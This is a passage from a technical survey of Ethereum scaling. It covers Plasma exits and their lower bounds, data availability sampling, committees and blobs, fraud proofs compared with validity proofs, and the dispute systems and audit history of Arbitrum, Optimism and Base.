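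The confirmation signature protects a sender whose payment ends up in a withheld block. If Alice cannot download block 120, she cannot tell whether it contains her payment, so she does not sign the confirmation. She can then exit with her original 10 ether, since a challenger would need her confirmation to stop her.

However, every user must check the whole chain at least once a week and react quickly to an invalid block. To leave time for challenges to claims on very old outputs, the contract treats any output more than seven days old as if it came from the oldest block of the past seven days. Suppose the operator posts an invalid block on day 0 and Alice holds one of these older outputs. If she claims on day 5, her output counts as two days older than the invalid block, so she comes first. If she claims on day 8, it counts as a day younger, so the operator comes first.

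A commenter on the specification found a gap in this protection. An operator that sees a large deposit coming can post an invalid block just before it, so that the invented output is older than the deposit. Someone replied with a suggestion to set a minimum interval between the operator's blocks, so that users could check the latest block and deposit before the next one.

### Mass exits

When a block is missing, all users have to claim within about a week. At 15 transactions a second, Ethereum processes about 9 million in that time, so 10 million users could not all leave even if nobody else used Ethereum. Fees would also rise sharply, and a user with $5 on the Plasma chain would not pay $10 to withdraw it. A reply in the discussion of *Minimal Viable Plasma* calls this a fundamental flaw and estimates that it limits such systems to roughly 100 to 1,000 times the base chain's capacity.

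An operator that withholds block data faces no penalty on Ethereum, because the root it posts looks like any other. Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues add in *Lower Bounds for Off-Chain Protocols* that an attacker can wait until Ethereum is already congested, or attack several Plasma chains at once. Giving users two weeks to react would help, but it would make every ordinary withdrawal take two weeks.

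Poon and Buterin hoped to make mass exits much cheaper. In their plan, an organiser checks the chain up to the last available block, collects signatures from users who want to leave, and posts a large bond. The organiser then submits a bitmap, a string of bits that marks which outputs to withdraw. They estimated that the bitmap would take one or two bits per output on Ethereum, or at most 2.5 megabytes for 10 million outputs. However, users would have to find an organiser in time, download everyone's signatures and sign a second time.

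### Plasma Cash and shared contracts

With Plasma Cash, users do not need to exit at once if the operator withholds a block. Each deposit becomes a coin with its own number, which users can transfer only as a whole. Alice can leave her coins on the Plasma chain and watch the contract, and she has to act only if someone tries to withdraw one of them. To force a thousand users to respond, an attacker has to make false claims on their coins, and the contract can identify who made those claims.

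The disadvantage is that users cannot split or merge coins. If Alice holds 6 ether as 600 coins of 0.01 ether, she has to withdraw 600 coins. She could claim them all in one short message if their numbers were consecutive, but payments scatter the numbers. Users could periodically swap coins to restore the order, but an attacker can refuse to cooperate.

Neither design suits general smart contracts, because both require every sum to have an owner who alone can spend it. An old proof that Alice owns a coin remains valid unless she has signed a later transaction, in which case a challenger can show the contract her signature. A token exchange, however, may hold one pool of money for thousands of traders, any of whom can change the pool's state by trading. If the latest block is missing, nobody can prove the current state, and an old proof is of little use because other people's trades may have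 changed Alice's share without her signature. It is also unclear who would be entitled to withdraw the pool.

Poon and Buterin intended Plasma for smart contracts and proposed dividing large computations among a tree of chains. But their cheap method of mass exit requires funds to be recorded as transaction outputs. With ordinary accounts, they said, users could make only simple withdrawals.

### A limit on every Plasma design

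Minimal Viable Plasma has short exit claims but needs mass exits, while Plasma Cash avoids mass exits but can require long claims. Dziembowski and colleagues proved that no design can have both advantages. Let n be the number of users, and let the operator lock up collateral equal to a fraction γ of their money. For every secure design, there is an attack that, with a probability of at least about 1/16, has one of two effects:

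- honest users who did not want to leave, or an honest operator, have to send the contract more than (n − ⌈γn⌉ log₂ n − 5)/4 bits in total, or
- a single honest user who wants to leave has to send at least that many bits.

In both cases, the contract cannot tell who is at fault.

The proof measures how much information the contract needs. Each user starts with one coin, and V is a random group of users that does not include Alice. Everyone in V pays their coin to Alice, who leaves with all the money she has received. The users outside V receive no information from the operator. The members of V then pretend they never paid Alice and try to withdraw their old coins, while the users outside V try to withdraw theirs.

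A secure contract has to pay the users outside V and refuse nearly everyone in V, so the earlier messages to it must identify the members of V. Describing a random group takes about one bit per user. Dziembowski and colleagues divide the messages into four sets, one of which must contain at least a quarter of this information. If that set is Alice's exit claim, her exit is large. Otherwise, the information came from people who had not asked to leave. The messages don't show who is at fault, because they would be the same if the users outside V were only pretending not to hear from the operator.

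For a million users and no collateral, the bound is about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. This is far more than one user's exit needs with a Merkle proof, which takes only 640 bytes for one account among a million. Divided among a million users, however, the bound is a quarter of a bit each, less than in Poon and Buterin's bitmap. The theorem therefore implies that mass action is unavoidable if exits are to stay short, but it doesn't rule out mass action that uses little data per user.

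Collateral weakens the bound, which reaches zero when γ is about 1/log₂ n. Dziembowski and colleagues consider the collateral this requires impractical, describing it as roughly of the same order as the users' total deposits. For a million users, however, it is only about 5% of those deposits. A bound of zero does not mean that a better design exists.

The theorem needs no cryptographic assumptions, so stronger cryptography cannot avoid it. Validity proofs do not help either, since they can show that an operator computed something correctly but not that it published the data. Rollups satisfy the theorem trivially because their operators post every transaction on the base chain, and so send a large amount of data all the time.

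### Paying for data on Ethereum

A rollup posts its batches on Ethereum in full, so the contract needs no further evidence that they are available, because Ethereum's nodes reject any block with missing data. Any user can therefore build a Merkle proof, even if the sequencer and the proposers disappear. Users can also make the rollup process a withdrawal through forced inclusion, so they do not have to hurry to leave. This works for pooled contracts too, because everyone can work out the state of the pool.

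However, a rollup has to pay for every byte it posts. Until March 2024, rollups put their batches in the data field of ordinary Ethereum transactions, at 16 gas per non-zero byte. A batch of 128 kilobytes could use about 2.1 million gas. At a gas price of 50 gwei, this is about 0.1 ether, or $270 at the ether price of $2,560 used earlier. If 1,000 transactions shared the batch, the data cost 27 cents per transaction.

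Blobs gave rollups a separate data space with its own fee. A blob holds 128 kilobytes. Contracts cannot read it directly, but they can check any piece of it against a short commitment. Ethereum's nodes delete each blob after about 18 days, which is longer than the 12.8 days that a dispute on Arbitrum One can take. Once the blobs are deleted, a new validator can reconstruct the rollup's state only if someone has kept a copy of the data or the state.

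In 2025, Chaliasos and colleagues found that the base fee for blobs had typically been around 1 wei per unit of blob gas since blobs were introduced. At that price, a full blob costs 131,072 wei, far less than a cent. Optimism pays much more for the 21,000 gas used by the transaction that posts a batch. The blob fee occasionally spikes, for example when users write many "inscriptions", pieces of data attached to transactions, on rollups.

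### Checking a block with a few samples

Blobs made data cheaper, but every node still had to download all of them, which limited how many Ethereum could carry. It could carry more if nodes could check that data was available without downloading everything. Requesting a few random pieces would usually miss small gaps. If a block producer hides one piece in 10,000, a node that requests 15 random pieces misses the gap 99.85% of the time.

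Erasure codes add extra pieces to the data so that nodes can restore small missing parts. Reed–Solomon codes do this with polynomials, as in the low-degree extensions described earlier. If the data consists of two pieces, 3 and 5, the line f(t) = 3 + 2t passes through them at f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 5, and gives two extra pieces, f(2) = 7 and f(3) = 9. Any two of the four numbers determine the line and therefore the original data.

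An erasure code can extend k pieces of data to 2k, any k of which are enough to recover the original. To make the data unrecoverable, a producer has to hide more than half of the extended pieces. The chance that 15 random requests all miss the hidden pieces is then below 1 in 32,000.

This works only if the producer has coded the data correctly. A dishonest producer could commit to 3, 5, 8 and 1, which do not lie on a line. Nodes could then receive every piece they request and still disagree about the data. To prove the coding error, a node has to send about as much data as the original block.

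Al-Bassam and colleagues shorten this proof by arranging the data in a k × k square of pieces. They extend every row and column with a Reed–Solomon code to form a 2k × 2k square, and compute a Merkle root for each row and column. A node can then prove an error by supplying enough pieces to rebuild one row or column. For a one-megabyte block, the proof is about 27 kilobytes.

With the square, a producer needs to hide only about a quarter of the pieces. A node can restore any row or column once it has k of its pieces, and can use the restored pieces to repair others. To prevent this, a producer has to hide at least k + 1 pieces in each of k + 1 rows, or (k + 1)² of the 4k² pieces. If a node requests s different pieces at random, the chance that it misses all the hidden ones is

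∏ (1 − (k + 1)²/(4k² − i)) ≈ (3/4)^s,

where i runs from 0 to s − 1 and the approximation holds for large k. For 15 samples, this is 1.3%, and for 30 it is 0.02%. Al-Bassam and colleagues put the chance of detection with 15 samples at more than 99%. Their formula gives this for k = 32 but only 98.7% for large squares. For a one-megabyte block, 15 samples with their Merkle proofs and all the row and column roots take up less than 10 kilobytes.

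A producer could send a node the 15 pieces it requests and withhold everything else. The scheme therefore needs enough honest nodes sampling and sharing pieces to rebuild the block together. With k = 32, they need 3,008 of the 4,096 pieces to be certain of rebuilding it, and 280 nodes taking 20 samples each have a more than 99% chance of collecting that many. With k = 128, it takes about 4,500 nodes.

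The producer can still fool the first nodes that ask. It answers requests until one more piece would make the block recoverable, and then stops. Nodes that already have all their samples accept a block that nobody can rebuild. To prevent this, requests have to be anonymous and arrive in random order, so the producer cannot choose which nodes to satisfy. Al-Bassam and colleagues also assume that each sampling node is connected to at least one honest full node and that messages arrive within a known time. Nodes have to wait that long in case a proof of incorrect coding arrives.

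Sampling works for a blockchain because each node can decide for itself whether to accept a block. A smart contract cannot request data over the network, so it cannot use sampling to check a Plasma operator. Users could sample the data themselves, but *Erasure coding (Reed-Solomon) for Plasma data availability*, an online discussion, notes that an operator could return only the pieces they request. Protecting users would again require many samplers and private requests.

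### Ethereum since December 2025

Ethereum introduced sampling in its Fusaka upgrade, which is now running. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) set the activation date as 3 December 2025. PeerDAS, the sampling system, extends each blob to twice its length and divides the result into 128 columns, any 64 of which are enough to restore the rest. An ordinary node downloads at least eight columns, equal to an eighth of the original blob data. Producers also supply cryptographic proofs that each piece belongs to a correctly coded blob, so nodes need not wait for fraud proofs about the coding.

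Wagner and Zapico analyse the system for cryptographers in *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*, but warn that their analysis covers one version of the specification and may not hold for later ones. In *From Indexing to Coding*, Grundei, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2025) object that existing methods restrict nodes to a fixed set of coded pieces, and propose another coding method.

Ethereum has a maximum number of blobs per block and a lower target, above which the fee rises. Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025) gives this schedule:

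| Date | Target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 December 2025 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 January 2026 | 14 | 21 |

The target rose from about 0.8 to 1.8 megabytes every 12 seconds. According to The Defiant, the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would allow more blobs per block by giving blocks more time to spread through the network. In August 2026, the *Glamsterdam* page on ethereum.org listed the upgrade for the last quarter of the year, without a confirmed date. A trial on the Hoodi test network was due on 27 October.

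### Committees and external data layers

Some chains avoid Ethereum's data fees by posting only the hash of each batch and having a committee store the batch itself. Such a chain is called an optimium if it uses fraud proofs, as Arbitrum Nova does, and a validium if it uses validity proofs. The sequencer has to post enough committee signatures with each hash to ensure that at least one honest member has the batch. If at most f members are dishonest, f + 1 signatures are enough.

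If a committee has six members and the chain requires five signatures, at least one signature comes from an honest member as long as at least two of the six are honest. That member must also keep the batch and provide it on request. However, any two members can block approval by refusing to sign, so some chains post the whole batch on Ethereum if the signatures do not arrive in time.

A wholly dishonest committee can help a proposer steal from an optimium, because nobody else has the data to dispute a false state. In a validium, it cannot get a false state accepted, but it can leave users unable to prove their balances. The dispute games of Capretto and colleagues would keep out batches with unavailable data even if every member is dishonest, but they offer no remedy if the committee stops processing transactions.

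External data layers spread the task of keeping data available over a larger network. Eigen Labs' *EigenDA Whitepaper* describes a system in which operators store erasure-coded data and sign for it, with each signature weighted by the operator's stake. Users then depend on how much of the stake honest operators hold, so one honest operator with a small stake may not be enough.

| Where the data is | Who must be honest | If this fails |
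|---|---|---|
| With a Plasma operator | Nobody, but users must watch and act in time | Users who react too late can lose money |
| With a committee | At least one member who signed | Theft from an optimium, frozen accounts in a validium |
| On a stake-weighted data layer | Operators with enough of the stake | The same |
| On Ethereum, with sampling | Enough of Ethereum's stake and enough sampling nodes | Rollups can lose access to their data |

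### Plasma with validity proofs

Validity proofs have renewed interest in Plasma, mainly as a safeguard for validiums. If a validium's committee withholds the data, users may be unable to withdraw their funds. A Plasma exit would let them withdraw the last coins they can prove they own. Poon and Buterin suggested in 2017 that requiring a validity proof for every state change would make it harder for an operator to steal from users who were not watching. With such proofs, the operator in the earlier example could not have created 1,000 ether out of nothing, because no valid proof for block 150 would exist. Buterin returned to the idea in 2023, after validity proofs for general smart contracts became practical.

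Plasma still needs exit games when it uses validity proofs. People who spent their money in a withheld block can try to withdraw their old balances, as the members of V do in the proof by Dziembowski and colleagues. Their theorem also applies to this kind of Plasma, so users still face either mass action or large exits. For example, StarkDEX, an exchange with validity proofs, used a committee to certify that its data was available and planned to rely on the blockchain alone later. Dziembowski and colleagues replied that relying on the blockchain alone was impossible in general for an exchange with divisible money and short exits, unless its operator put up huge collateral.

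Combining Plasma with validity proofs works better for payments and individually owned tokens than for pooled contracts. A validity proof can show that a trade changed the pool correctly, but if the data is missing, traders still cannot prove how much of the pool is theirs.

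## Fraud proofs compared with validity proofs

A rollup that uses validity proofs instead of fraud proofs accepts a state commitment only if a proof comes with it. A machine called a prover runs the rollup's program on a batch and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ends in the committed state. The contract checks the proof in one transaction without executing the batch. Developers usually call these proofs ZK proofs because many come from zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which can prove the execution of any program compiled for them.

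### Silence and soundness

Under fraud proofs, a proposer can use a false state to withdraw all the funds in the bridge if nobody challenges it in time. Validity proofs do not require a challenger, because the contract rejects any state without a valid proof and the proposer cannot produce one for a false state.

That protection depends on soundness, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) warns that an attacker who can forge a proof can create tokens from nothing, rewrite the state and steal funds. Honest users might recompute the state and notice the theft, but they would have no time to object if the rollup relied on validity proofs alone.

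Soundness can fail even if the cryptography is secure. A zkVM turns each instruction into equations that relate the machine's state before and after the instruction. If the equations for addition don't fully constrain the result, a prover can prove that 6 + 3 = 8. A one-step contract with a similar mistake would also accept 8, so both designs need a correct virtual machine and a correctly compiled program.

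| | Fraud proofs | Validity proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A false state gets through if | Nobody challenges it in time, or the one-step contract is wrong | The proof system is unsound, or the program is wrong |
| A correct state has to wait if | An attacker disputes it | The prover is offline or cannot handle the batch |
| Effect of missing data | Possible theft | Possibly frozen accounts |
| Effect of censorship on Ethereum | Theft, if it outlasts the window | Delay |

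### Proving every block or watching for errors

A rollup with validity proofs pays for proving all the time. If it produces n blocks a week, each costing P to prove, and posts m proofs, each costing V to check on Ethereum, its weekly cost is

nP + mV.

With fraud proofs, the weekly cost is

kS + dX + rL,

where k servers watch the rollup at a cost of S each, d is the expected number of disputes, X is the cost of a dispute, L is the money locked up by the challenge window, and r is the weekly interest rate.

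Teixeira and a co-author collected estimates of P for a Cartesi-funded analysis. They took the average cost of proving one Ethereum block from public dashboards and compared the provers' security. The usual security target is 128 bits, meaning that forging a proof takes about 2^128 operations.

| Prover | Cost per Ethereum block | Reaches 128 bits | Withstands quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
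| SP1 Hypercube | $0.02 | No | No |
| Pico | $0.03 | No | Yes |
| ZisK | $0.075 | Yes | No |
| R0VM | $0.21 | No | Yes |

The cheapest proofs therefore did not have the largest security margin. More security also typically means larger proofs, according to the Ethereum Foundation.

Rollup blocks can cost more to prove than Ethereum blocks. For Succinct, the company behind SP1, proving an Ethereum block cost 2 cents, while proving an OP Mainnet block cost 21 cents. Teixeira and his co-author used a cost of 33 cents for a block with 5 million gas, and excluded much higher prices from another proving service. At one block every two seconds, this comes to about $5.2 million a year. They also cite Arbitrum's estimate of $14 million a year for Arbitrum One. Using two independent proof systems would at least double the cost.

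To compare the two formulas, take the earlier liquidity provider that pays out $10 million a day. Suppose that ten servers watch the rollup at $520 a month each, that there is one dispute a year, and that interest is 5% a year. With validity proofs, the rollup posts one proof an hour, which takes 500,000 gas to check. At the gas price of 100 gwei used for disputes above, the weekly costs are:

| | Fraud proofs | Validity proofs |
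|---|---|---|
| Proving 302,400 blocks | – | $99,800 |
| Checking proofs on Ethereum | – | $21,500 |
| Watching | $1,200 | – |
| Disputes | $170 | – |
| Interest on withdrawals in progress | $67,100 | $400 |
| Total | $68,500 | $121,700 |

Almost all the cost of fraud proofs here is interest, which grows with the amount withdrawn. With these figures, validity proofs are cheaper once withdrawals exceed about $18 million a day, or $12.5 million if a block costs 21 cents to prove. Users who withdraw pay the interest, while all users pay for proving through their fees.

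Proving also takes time. Teixeira and his co-author assume 3.5 minutes per block, during which the rollup produces 105 more blocks, so it would need about 105 provers working in parallel to keep up.

### One proof instead of bisection

OP Succinct Lite and Kailua prove nothing unless there is a dispute. They keep the challenge window but replace bisection with a validity proof. In OP Succinct Lite, Succinct's system for rollups built with Optimism's software, a dispute has four steps:

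1. A proposer posts a state commitment and a bond.
2. Anyone who disagrees posts a bond within the challenge window, which might be 12 hours. The challenger does not have to prove anything.
3. The proposer or a third party submits a validity proof of the claim.
4. If the proof arrives before a second deadline, the claim stands. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game*, a specification for the same kind of dispute, allows only one challenge per claim, because a second challenge could reset the deadline.

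A false claim stands if nobody challenges it. Once someone challenges a claim, it is rejected unless someone proves it, even if it is correct. Optimism acknowledges that an attacker could fill the rollup with transactions so hard to prove that an honest claim exceeds the prover's limits. The honest claim then loses, along with every later claim that builds on it, unless a guardian cancels the disputes or pauses the system.

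In Kailua, the challenger has to produce the proof. Teixeira and his co-author describe the settings used by BOB, another rollup built with Optimism's software:

1. A proposer posts a bond of 0.5 ether and the final state after 12 hours, or 21,600 blocks. It also posts the state after every six blocks, which makes 3,600 states in all.
2. A validator re-executes the blocks and finds the first wrong state.
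3. It submits a validity proof for the six blocks that lead to that state. This defeats the whole claim and wins the bond.

This is the earlier k-part search with k = 3,600 and a single round. The states take up 115 kB, slightly less than a blob holds. At 3 billion instructions per block, bisection would need another 35 rounds to get from six blocks to one instruction, and the validity proof replaces those rounds.

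At 33 cents a block, proving six blocks costs $2. Defending a claim of the same length under OP Succinct Lite requires proving all 21,600 blocks, which costs about $7,100. The challenger's bond in that system must exceed this amount, or an attacker could make honest proposers lose money by challenging correct claims. Both systems need far less money than Base's old bisection disputes, in which, according to Base, the bonds could reach hundreds of ether.

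*SI-RVP*, a design posted on an Ethereum research forum, keeps bisection but moves it off the blockchain. A validity proof then covers only the disputed MIPS instruction. The four main transactions used 720,483 gas on a test network, but this was a single run, too little evidence to establish typical gas use.

### Who can afford to defend

Teixeira and his co-author argue that disputes with a single proof still need a long window, because the window's length depends on censorship, not on the number of moves.

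Their second objection concerns the defender's resources. Suppose an attacker posts a false claim for each of the 3,600 parts in all fourteen 12-hour periods open during a week. To refute all 50,400 claims, the honest side has to prove the whole week's blocks, which costs about $100,000 upfront. A validator with a hundredth of the necessary computing power can still keep false states out, but the rollup then advances at a hundredth of its normal speed. Proving the blocks one after another would take about two years at 3.5 minutes each, not the one year that Teixeira and his co-author give.

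The attack is expensive too, requiring 25,200 ether in bonds, or $64.5 million at $2,560 per ether. The $100,000 for the defence excludes gas. At a gas price of 100 gwei, checking 50,400 proofs costs 2,520 ether, or $6.5 million, so the attacker loses about ten times what the honest side spends. At 1 gwei, the ratio is almost 400.

The attacker can avoid most of this loss by refuting its own claims first, as in Lee's attack on bond rewards. It can prepare each proof before it posts the claim. It can also put two errors in the claim, an early one that is expensive to prove and a later, invented one that is cheap to prove. The honest validator has to prove the first error, while the attacker recovers its bond by proving the second. Teixeira and his co-author recommend paying only for a proof of the earliest error and burning half the bond, which cuts the ratios above to at least 5 and almost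 200. They consider a ratio of 100 the minimum for a secure system.

The main objection to Kailua is that one honest validator with a laptop can protect a rollup's funds but cannot keep the rollup advancing during a large attack, while a business with several million dollars available could. Cartesi develops Dave, the rival design that comes out best in the comparison, but this objection does not depend on who paid for the analysis.

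### Base's two kinds of proof

In 2026, Base began requiring at least one of two kinds of proof for every proposal. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* dates the change, part of an upgrade named Azul, to 26 May. Base's *Proof System* gives two reasons for abandoning the old design, which accepted claims without proofs: withdrawals took at least seven days, and a false state could go through if challengers could not fund every dispute.

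The first kind comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer that runs a known program and signs the result. Base uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the signing key never leaves the enclave. These signatures take little computation to produce, but users have to trust Amazon, and only provers that Base has registered can submit them. The second kind is a validity proof from SP1, which anyone may submit.

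A typical proposal goes as follows:

1. An enclave re-executes the next 600 blocks and signs the resulting state commitment.
2. The proposer posts the signed commitment on Ethereum with a bond of 0.05 ether. It also posts the state after every 30 blocks.
3. Challengers compute the same states themselves and compare them.
4. Anyone can add a validity proof of the same result, which shortens the wait.
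5. If no challenge succeeds, the proposal becomes final at the end of the wait.

Either kind of proof is enough on its own, but the wait is much shorter if both support the proposal:

| Proofs | Wait under Azul | Wait since Beryl |
|---|---|---|
| TEE only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Validity proof only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Both | 1 day | 1 day |

Base's documentation dates the next upgrade, Beryl, to 25 June 2026, although The Block's *Base delays Beryl hard fork over B20 registry timing issue* (2026) reported a postponement to 26 June. Base (2026) explains that proposals rarely take the one-day path because the validity proof costs too much. Most users therefore now wait five days instead of seven. The liquidity provider in the example above would have $50 million tied up instead of $70 million.

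According to Base, the five days leave time to detect and disable a faulty prover. They no longer have to allow for a long exchange of moves.

Suppose an enclave signs a false state for blocks 61 to 90 of a proposal. A challenger submits a validity proof of the correct state for those 30 blocks, which overrules the enclave. At 33 cents a block, the proof costs about $10, though busier blocks cost more. The contract then waits seven days before giving the challenger the bond, because the challenger's proof might also be false. Under Base's contract specification, anyone can answer such a challenge with a validity proof of the original state.

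Two validity proofs of different states for the same blocks cannot both be right, so the proof system has a fault. The contract removes the contradicted proof and stops accepting validity proofs for any proposal until Base upgrades or reconfigures the system. It does the same for two contradictory TEE proofs. Base's *Challenger* describes removing the TEE proof first and then the validity proof if both support a false state. New proposals then stop until Base repairs the system.

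These rules detect a faulty prover only if someone submits a conflicting proof. If an attacker forges one proof and nobody responds within five days, the false state stands. L2BEAT therefore still describes Base as an optimistic rollup whose validation uses single-round fraud proofs.

Coinbase, the company behind Base, also keeps considerable control. L2BEAT reports that a Coinbase-run group can change the list of TEE provers without the security council's approval. If a contradiction disables validity proofs, outsiders can neither propose a state nor overrule an enclave. Users then depend on the registered provers and the guardian, which can cancel proposals.

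### Optimism's move towards validity proofs

On 12 February 2026, Optimism (2026) chose Succinct as its first preferred provider of ZK proofs, starting with OP Mainnet. Optimism promised validity proofs that would eliminate the challenge period. Succinct offers these in the full version of OP Succinct, which proves every transaction, whereas the Lite version proves only disputed claims. Succinct expected OP Mainnet to adopt OP Succinct "in the coming months".

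In July 2026, Optimism's documentation still described bisection to a single instruction as the way its chains secure withdrawals. Optimism has also written a specification for *ZK Dispute Game*, which each chain can turn on or off. The first supported prover is SP1. These documents do not show that OP Mainnet has switched to validity proofs.

The specification also differs from the plan in the announcement. It keeps a challenge window for claims without a proof. A claim proved before anyone challenges it can skip the rest of that window, but a further delay remains so that the guardian can intervene.

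### The case for keeping interactive disputes

Bisection relies on much simpler cryptography than validity proofs do. It needs a collision-resistant hash function and a contract that executes one instruction correctly, while Base says the mathematics behind ZK provers is difficult to implement soundly. But the contract is not simple, and Base found its old one, which emulated a virtual machine, hard to maintain.

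Interactive disputes also need no proofs while everyone is honest, and heavier traffic lengthens a dispute only slightly. Teixeira and his co-author consider a rollup with 400 times the throughput of their example. At the same proving price per unit of gas, proving a week's blocks would cost about $40 million, and that price would have to fall by 99.75% to keep the weekly bill at $100,000. Bisection would need only nine more rounds, although validators would still have to execute all the extra transactions.

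A rollup could also use bisection as a second check on validity proofs. Its contract would require a proof with every claim but still allow a week for an interactive challenge. If an attacker forged a proof, one honest validator could narrow the dispute to a single instruction and have the contract execute it. An attacker would therefore have to defeat both systems, which is much harder if the two do not share bugs.

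This second check removes fast withdrawals, the main benefit of validity proofs, while the rollup still pays for every proof. It is easiest to justify for a rollup that holds a lot of money but pays out little each day, because a soundness bug could drain the whole bridge and the delay holds up little money.

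## How deployed fraud-proof systems have performed since 2021

The case for interactive disputes depends partly on how they have worked with real money at stake, and that record is shorter than the history of the rollups themselves. Arbitrum One has held users' funds since 2021, but until June 2024 outsiders could not dispute a result on any of today's three largest optimistic rollups (Base, Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet).

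### Arbitrum's approved validators

Arbitrum One opened to the public in August 2021 with working fraud proofs. In December 2021 it was a beta version with centralised administration and permissioned fraud proofs, according to an overview of the chain from that month. Arbitrum confirms that only proposers on an approved list could post or challenge claims. A user who noticed a false claim could only alert someone on the list and hope they would act.

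Felten and Jordan (2023) explained in *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains* that Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, kept the list of approved validators because the old protocol was open to the delay attacks described earlier. BoLD limits the delay, which made the list unnecessary. Arbitrum launched BoLD on a test network on 11 December 2024 and on Arbitrum One on 12 February 2025. By then the list had been in use for three and a half years.

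The Arbitrum DAO's proposal to activate BoLD added a two-day grace period between the end of a dispute and the winning claim taking effect, which leaves time to intervene if a bug lets the wrong side win. Arbitrum expects "very few proposers" even now that anyone may post claims, because one proposer is enough to keep the chain running.

### Optimism's retreat in 2024

Optimism launched without usable fraud proofs and still had none nearly two years later, when Galaxy, a financial firm, compared it with another project. Withdrawals depended entirely on the project's own proposer until 10 June 2024, when Optimism opened its dispute system to everyone. Two months later it closed the system again, as The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported on 17 August.

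Three groups of auditors, Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena, had found vulnerabilities. Mofi, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, listed twelve to be fixed. OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software and employs Mofi, rated two as high severity, three as medium and seven as low. The five more serious ones were:

- *Wrong block number (Code4rena, high).* The contract gave the virtual machine the wrong block number. If a proposer had correctly claimed the state after block 13, an attacker could counter the claim with a valid run that continued to block 14.
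- *Unchecked memory requests (Cantina, high).* When a program asked for memory, Cannon did not check the limits. An address could wrap around to zero and give access to the program's own instructions. An attacker who managed to overwrite them could make the machine run other code, and the contract would accept the result.
- *False input data (Code4rena, medium).* Large preimages enter the oracle in parts, and others then have time to object. An attacker could skip this objection period and put invalid data into the oracle.
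- *Overwritten results (Spearbit, medium).* The oracle runs some expensive cryptographic functions on Ethereum. An attacker could call one with too little gas, so that it failed, and store the failure in place of the correct result.
- *Too little time (Code4rena, medium).* An attacker could leave an honest challenger too little time to finish its last move. The dispute would still end correctly, but the challenger would lose its bonds.

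The first four could have made the wrong side win. The memory flaw was the least certain, because the auditors supplied no working attack and OP Labs believed the Go language's memory protection prevented one. A delegate representing Optimism's token holders objected that calling this flaw "high" was misleading when Cantina had rated it "critical".

OP Labs also found that Cannon had used up its roughly 1.1 GB of memory on a test network and was close to doing so on OP Mainnet. A program that runs out of memory cannot confirm a correct claim, so this was a danger even without an attacker. The upgrade reduced how long the program had to keep incomplete batches in memory.

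### How the fallback worked

Optimism's bridge accepts withdrawals based on only one type of dispute contract at a time. The Optimism Foundation, as Deputy Guardian, could change this type, and it selected a permissioned version in which only the proposer run by OP Labs could post claims. As a reply to the proposal noted, this required no new code because the June launch had included the ability to switch.

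The change invalidated every pending withdrawal. Users had to prove their withdrawals again, against a claim from the trusted proposer, and wait another week. Reopening the system would have the same effect. Mofi gave the example of a withdrawal begun six days before the upgrade, which would take 13 days in total.

According to Mofi, nobody had exploited the flaws and users' money was never at risk. OP Labs' monitoring could detect any use of the listed flaws, and the Foundation could then cancel the affected dispute or activate the fallback. This is a reasonable argument that the funds were safe, but it relies on the Foundation's ability to override the fraud proofs.

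Some delegates were uneasy for that reason. One pointed out that no outside auditor had reviewed the fixes. OP Labs' rules did not require an audit, because OP Labs classed errors in the dispute contracts as a risk to liveness and reputation, not to funds. Another delegate replied that if Optimism often used the fallback, it would mostly rely on trusted people, which would defeat the purpose of opening the system. Another reply defended the policy, saying that auditors had checked the safeguards before launch and that none of the new flaws bypassed them.

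OP Labs scheduled the upgrade, named Granite, for 11 September 2024 and planned to lift the fallback afterwards. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company blog, permissionless proofs returned with Granite that month. Mofi also proposed that, in later cases, the Foundation would activate the fallback before publishing a flaw that was cheap to exploit. If exploiting the flaw required a long and expensive dispute, OP Labs would publish it at once and the Foundation would cancel any dispute that used it.

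Auditors have continued to find flaws, including some reported on 27 January 2026 in Kona, the newer program for deriving the rollup's state, which was then only a backup. According to Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026), the auditors confirmed the fixes on 19 February, but Optimism kept the fixes private until 26 March so that other chains could upgrade first. Celo (2026), another rollup that uses Kona, fixed two flaws on 28 April. One could make correct proofs fail, and the other let a dishonest proposer start a proof from something other than the agreed state.

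### Counting disputes

Every move in a dispute is an Ethereum transaction, so anyone could in principle count them. L2BEAT's profiles of the three large rollups cover upgrades, outages and value, but don't give the number of disputes opened, disputes narrowed to a single step, or bonds forfeited. There seems to be no published report of a live dispute under BoLD, and there is no publicly known case of a false state commitment allowing a theft from any of the three rollups.

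Every claim on Optimism opens a numbered dispute contract, called a game, even if nobody disputes it, so the game number is not a count of disputes. According to a commenter on Mofi's proposal, the first game after the switch to the fallback was number 1,633. The system had been open for roughly 1,600 hours, and a developer put the normal rate at about one claim an hour, so almost all of these games came from routine claims.

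A useful count for OP Mainnet would include only games in which someone challenged the original claim, and would record how many reached a one-step proof, which side won and how much the loser forfeited. For Arbitrum One, the count would start with claims that faced a rival claim.

Someone would also have to find out why each claimant posted a false claim, because a developer testing the system, a validator with faulty software and a thief can all post one and lose a bond. A thief would usually also try to prove a withdrawal against the false state, which the other two have no reason to do. Developers could help by publishing the addresses they use for tests.

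Kroma, a smaller rollup, describes a system in which anyone can be a validator and challenge a claim, and a validity proof settles the dispute. The misconfigured virtual machine on Kroma in 2024, mentioned earlier, was an operator's mistake, but if it led to a failed claim or challenge, a simple count would list that alongside attempted thefts. Kroma does not appear to have a public count of its challenges either.

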